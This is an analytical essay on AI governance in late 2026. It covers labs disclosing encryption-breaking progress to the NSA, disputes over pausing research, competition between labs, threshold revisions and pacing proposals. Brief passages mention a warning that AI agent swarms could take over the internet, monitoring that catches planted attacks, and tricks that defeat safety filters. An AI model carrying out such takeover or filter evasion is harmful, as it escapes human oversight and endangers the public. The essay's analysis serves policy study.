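Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military communications by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. VandeHei reports that during the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but the progress was a precursor signal because they thought they plausibly could with enough computing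 power.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies assessed that these discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

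Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the next day. It had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems and warned organisations that it was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

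On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They moved the planned upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods.

One reason to speed up the move to new encryption before there is an immediate threat is that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, as the NSA warned. No later upgrade can protect those copies. Suppose an attack becomes practical in eight years, and an organisation's records have to stay secret for five. If the organisation switches to new encryption in four years, anything it sends in the last year before the switch will become readable before its five years are up. If it switches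 in six months, everything it sends from now on will stay secret for long enough.

### Acting without publishing the findings

A replacement already existed, so governments could speed up this defence without revealing the weaknesses. The new standards use different mathematics, so the advice to switch is the same whichever older algorithm has the flaw. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods without saying that any of them was broken. The agency also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

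President Trump had signed an order in June giving agencies until 2035 to finish the transition to quantum-resistant encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The original concern was quantum computers, but the same upgrade helps against weaknesses found by AI. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap algorithms, which is flexibility in Ansoff's sense, as the real measure of readiness.

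Secrecy still caused problems. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical quantum attack against the type of mathematics behind some of the replacement standards. Because the NSA gave no details, organisations could not tell whether its warning concerned the old encryption or the new. One that wrongly assumed it meant the new might have delayed the upgrade the NSA wanted. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still recommended upgrading quickly. Whitehouse's statement helped by separating the two discoveries and confirming the secret one without explaining it.

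This case was unusually favourable to early action because the companies reported what they had found, a tested defence was available, and most of the response involved governments and companies upgrading their own systems. Biological weapons are much harder to defend against because the public can't be made immune as easily as software can be updated.

### The dispute over pausing the research

The Trump administration also asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. On 6 December VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had done so. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused.

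The NSA is considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI-powered cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The rules could include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users of AI can discover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency might also see new findings first.

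The main argument for a pause is that China could steal the results. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

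Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. Once organisations know they should replace an old algorithm, finding another flaw in it may not change what they do, and would mostly create another secret for someone to steal. A flaw in the replacement standards would change their response, because they might be moving to something unsafe. The case for pausing attacks on the old methods is therefore stronger than the case for pausing tests of the new ones. But the two kinds of work may use similar techniques, so a rule that separates them could be hard to enforce.

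A pause also has to last long enough to be useful. Suppose the upgrade takes another 24 months, and a foreign laboratory would find the same weakness in 18. Pausing American research would reduce the risk of theft, but attackers would still have the weakness six months before the upgrade was finished. If the foreign laboratory were five years behind, a two-year pause could protect everyone. Nobody has published a good estimate of that gap, so part of the disagreement over pausing is about how far ahead the American companies are.

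The NSA has a conflict of interest because a weakness that endangers American networks may also help it read foreign messages. If the agency sees new findings first, someone outside it should help decide how soon defenders learn about them.

### Rules based on weak evidence

Critics of early regulation worry that a poor rule will stay in force after the evidence changes. SB 53's computing threshold could quickly become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then in a year a developer could match a model that is now just above the threshold with about a third of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to change both the number and the measure used. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its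 main definitions every year, though the legislature still has to adopt them.

A regulator could also use graded burdens of proof, demanding documents on reasonable suspicion, ordering tests if the documents did not resolve the doubt, and restricting a model only when danger was more likely than not. That last standard would be too demanding under the cost rule, because restriction in the example was already worthwhile at an 8% chance of danger. It would be better to let the regulator restrict a model briefly on weaker evidence, then require stronger evidence to extend the restriction. The developer should have to provide access for testing during that time, because otherwise it could make the restriction lapse by withholding the evidence needed to extend it.

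### Capture and secrecy

Regulators depend on companies for much of their evidence and expertise, which makes regulatory capture likely. Large developers may support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or persuade officials to trust the companies' own tests. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heaviest duties, although a small company could also build a dangerous model. Anthropic's ladder and Easterly's council would both give leading companies a large role in shaping the response. Regulators would find it hard to do without these companies' knowledge, but they should not rely on it alone. Government testers, independent evaluators and whistleblowers can each challenge a company's account.

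Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. If the US administration has rejected several models without announcing it, outsiders cannot tell whether it treated competing companies equally or how many of its alarms were false. Some secrecy is reasonable when details would help an attacker, but the government could still publish the number of models it held back, the legal basis and the average delay, and let outside reviewers with security clearances examine each decision. An outside body can check a secret finding and vouch for it publicly, as the British did when they confirmed the encryption weakness.

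### Powers that outlast the threat

A government may also keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses are weaker than they appear. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, included 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

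Legislators find it easy to renew a power when they fear blame for the next attack, and a secret power is even easier to renew because few people can judge whether it worked. A sunset clause is more useful if it comes with a review that must be published by a set date, covering how the government used the power, what it appears to have prevented, and how many false alarms it caused.

A divided legislature might also let a useful safeguard lapse by accident under a sunset clause. Reporting requirements can reasonably be permanent, with regular reviews, because they impose little burden and supply the evidence for other decisions. The power to halt a model is a better candidate for automatic expiry. An individual restriction needs a much shorter limit, perhaps a few months, after which the regulator would have to retest the model and justify extending the restriction.

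## Competition, shifting thresholds and standing down

A sensible graduated response may fail in practice, partly because of competition. A company that restricts its own model on weak evidence bears a burden its rivals don't, whereas a regulator's restriction binds every developer. The response may also fail if the company moves a threshold just before a model reaches it, or has no plan for ending the response.

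### Why a careful company pays alone

The cost rule weighs a response against all the harm it prevents, but a company bears only part of that harm. Suppose two companies have similar models, each with a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, or 20 units on average. Restricting a model costs its developer 4 units and cuts the model's expected harm to 8. A company that restricts alone also loses 3 units of business to its rival. Each company bears a quarter of the harm from both models, for example through lawsuits and tighter regulation, and the public bears the rest. With these invented figures, one company's expected losses are:

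| | Rival restricts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company restricts | 8 | 14 |
| Company carries on | 4 | 10 |

Whatever the rival does, the company loses 4 units less by carrying on. If both companies carry on for this reason, each loses 10 units, compared with 8 if both had restricted. Including the public's share, the total loss is 40 units instead of 24.

A company would restrict alone if it lost less than 3 units in total by doing so, since 3 units is its quarter share of the 12 units of harm prevented. This may explain why Anthropic can promise to keep its biology filters, which most customers never notice, whatever its rivals do, though a promise to pause for a long time is much harder to keep.

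Ambiguous evidence makes cooperation harder still. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

### Promises that depend on rivals

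Anthropic cited this collective-action problem as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

The argument depends on a stronger assumption than the table does. In the example, one company restricting alone still lowers the total loss from 40 units to 32. Restricting alone would raise the total loss only if it made the rival's model more than 40% more harmful. It is conceivable that a long pause could do this by giving the lead to a reckless company, but it is hard to believe that a filter would.

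Anthropic's policy includes two promises to delay models that cross its AI research threshold. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safeguards.

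Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, in which rivals are close behind and nobody knows how good their safeguards are. Anthropic is cautious when it is unsure about its own models' biological abilities, but it remains free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor adopts at similar cost, but doesn't commit to delaying for it.

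Anthropic may also point to its marginal risk to justify going ahead. This is the danger its models add beyond what other companies' models unavoidably pose. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must join the usual executives in approving the Risk Report.

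OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further by allowing the company to lower the safeguards it requires. OpenAI may do this if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

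Such clauses can weaken restraint even when every company follows them honestly. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could guide an attacker. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use another, so each company can truthfully report almost no marginal risk. Yet the danger would disappear if all five withdrew. OpenAI's first condition would not help, because no single company's decision changes the overall risk. Mengesha likewise objects that Anthropic's earlier clause of this kind relaxed its commitments without improving anyone's response to a crisis.

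The reply is that an unconditional promise may be worth little if the company would break it under pressure. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's pause commitment always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think keeping the promise while relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

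Competition is a better argument against pausing development than against keeping existing safeguards. A company that pauses may lose its position, but one that keeps a finished filter running gives up much less, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to remove a safeguard that already works.

### Exchanging plans in advance

Mengesha proposes that companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies show one another their if-then plans before a crisis. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry, and an independent panel would choose its scenarios. For each scenario, every participant would file its triggers, its planned response and the resources it had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and drills would test them.

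This would help companies that are willing to act if others do but cannot tell what the others intend. It would not be enough in the payoff example, where carrying on is better for each company even when it knows its rival will restrict. Mengesha also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. A bond of 5 units would change the outcome, because a company that carried on would then lose 9 units if its rival restricted and 15 if its rival did not, compared with 8 and 14 if the company restricted.

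Somebody would have to decide whether a trigger had occurred, which is the hardest question when the evidence is ambiguous. Mengesha leaves open who would start the registry and acknowledges that companies might file plans they could not or would not carry out. He accepts imperfect enforcement so that the registry can start early, with a few willing participants. This tradeoff seems reasonable, since a basic version needs little more than scenarios, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

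### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slower pace across the industry in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face, and proposed three steps that could overlap. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', as banks sometimes do with regulators' supervisors. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

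Leaders of other large AI companies quickly backed the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The first step has since made the most progress. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Evaluators inside several companies could provide some of the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's promises require. The second step is harder because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

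In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

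In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so Anthropic's 14-day waits fall well short of that aim. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

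A fixed wait has an advantage when evidence is ambiguous, since it begins without anyone having to decide whether a model is dangerous. But it ends on schedule, whatever the evaluators have found, unless the company extends it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but does not specify what would trigger that decision. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take.

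### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which misses gains made after pre-training, and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

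OpenAI wants common rules so that careful companies do not fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. In the payoff example, these details would determine whether a company gained by breaking the agreement.

A week earlier, Pachocki had also left open what the first limit would be and when it would start, according to *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with the clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless.

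### When a company moves its own threshold

Research may give companies good reason to revise a threshold, by showing that an ability is less dangerous than they feared or that a definition misses the real threat. A bad reason to revise one is that a model is about to reach it and the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic recognises the difference in its Roadmap, where it promises to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

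Timing is the most visible sign, though a weak one. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. But it revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, so if the revisions had been randomly timed, any given 30-day period would have had about a one-in-five chance of including at least one. Companies also study a threshold most closely just before it takes effect, so honest corrections tend to cluster then too.

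The published reason is more informative, because outsiders can check whether it fits the change and whether it would have been just as valid a year earlier. Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters for everyone is more likely to provide that access than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but it does not depend on any new test result, so Anthropic could have made it months before it needed the safeguards.

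Later behaviour provides further evidence:

| Revision | Timing | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Eight days before activation | Narrower protection | Anthropic activated the revised standard |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, July 2026 | A week before the date by which METR thinks a crossing was plausible | Harder to meet | Anthropic declared it met in November |
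| OpenAI's framework, August 2026 | During the assessment of Astra | Rewrite under way | OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later |

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. Its November declaration makes it less likely that it had moved the threshold to avoid the finding. The same applies to OpenAI and Astra, though both findings were easier to admit because neither required a new halt.

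An earlier change, in February 2026, may have mattered more. Until then, Anthropic had two AI research thresholds. The lower one was for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite replaced both thresholds with a single one based on the higher. By November, Anthropic's models had presumably approached or passed the lower threshold, so keeping it might have provided an earlier warning.

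Outside review of changes before they take effect would help most. Anthropic's board approves revisions in consultation with the Trust, but the company need not publish them until the day they take effect. It could instead give advance notice of any revision that loosens a rule, ask embedded evaluators to comment, and keep applying the old rule to models already in testing. If that is impractical, it could report each model's result under both rules, so readers could see what the revision changed.

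### Evidence for lowering an alert

A period without incidents is weak evidence that a model is harmless if the model was under restriction at the time. Suppose a model has a 20% probability of being dangerous, and a dangerous model under restriction has a 5% chance of causing a visible incident in a year. A year without incidents lowers the probability only to about 19%. If the model failed a new, independent test with the same error rates as the earlier easy test, the probability would fall to 4%, provided that the testers got the model to perform at its best.

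In the earlier example, the restriction was no longer worthwhile below a probability of about 8%. A developer should usually wait for a somewhat lower probability before lifting the restriction, so that small changes in test results do not lead it to switch repeatedly between lifting and reimposing it. If lifting the restriction takes 1 unit of retesting and engineering work and saves a year's burden, doing so is worthwhile only below about 5.6%.

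An alert can also end because defences have improved, even if the model is as capable as ever. Once organisations have replaced vulnerable encryption, for instance, an AI's ability to break the old methods matters less. A restriction may also stop preventing much harm because anyone can download an equally capable model. A company that lifts a restriction for this reason should say so, and should not suggest that the danger has passed.

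Altman offers a looser test for raising the shared limits. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), he said they could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". Confidence can grow simply because nothing has gone wrong for a while. A better rule would specify the required evidence in advance, such as a monitoring system that catches a stated share of planted attacks.

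### Who should end a response

Staff who see a warning need to be able to start a response quickly, but ending it can usually wait for a second opinion. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on safeguards, so those who would gain from lifting a restriction can also approve the change. Anthropic already requires the board and the Trust to approve some decisions that rely on marginal risk, and it could require the same approval before removing a major safeguard. Embedded evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their view.

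If an alert is too hard to lower, managers will expect its restrictions to last for years and will be reluctant to impose them on weak evidence, much as Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. A policy of acting on weak evidence therefore needs a realistic way to lift restrictions.

Without a scheduled decision on whether to keep it, a conspicuous safeguard tends to become permanent. A manager who removes it will be blamed if an attack follows, but nobody is blamed for the useful work it blocks. The people it inconveniences, such as biologists whose questions a filter blocks, are few and scattered.

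Less visible safeguards tend to lapse instead. Engineers make temporary exceptions, new products fall outside the old controls, and nobody has time to investigate every alert. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and skilled staff, live indicators decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

Anthropic has a partial remedy for quiet lapses. If it departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, even temporarily, it must track the noteworthy changes and disclose them, usually in the next report. Reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders might learn of a lapse half a year late. A public list of active safeguards, each with an owner and a review date, would reveal both kinds of drift sooner.

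A planned end date for a delay is useful, but outsiders will know only that the time has passed unless the company also says what it did. Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In January, the company could publish what it improved and how it checked the result.

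### Whether warnings use up trust

False alarms about AI could make people less willing to listen to the next warning, as may have happened with tornado warnings. Mengesha adds that false alarms create pressure to relax standards. AI companies have a further problem because their warnings can also advertise the power of their products. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as marketing or seeking rules that would entrench its dominance.

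Staying silent also puts trust at risk, because silence can preserve a developer's credibility only while nothing happens. If a model caused serious harm and the public then learned that its developer had seen a precursor signal months earlier, people would have good reason to doubt the company's later reassurances. Silence also deprives others of time to prepare.

Overstatement is easier to avoid than false alarms. Someone who issues ten independent warnings, each correctly given a 10% chance of coming true, has about a 35% chance of seeing none of them come true. All ten would then look like mistakes if the warnings had presented each danger as imminent, but not if they had stated the probability. A company can also say whether it has shown that a model has a dangerous capability or has only failed to rule it out, and when it will report again.

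Amodei's September essay shows how difficult this is. In it, he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The date makes this warning more useful than a vague one. But the warning is about what a swarm could do, so a year without a takeover would not show that it was wrong. A forecast score on a named test would be easier to check.

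People may also believe a warning more readily when the company giving it makes a sacrifice. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are sacrifices of this kind, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies gave up. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay and waiting period, so investors do not seem to have expected either to hurt the business much.
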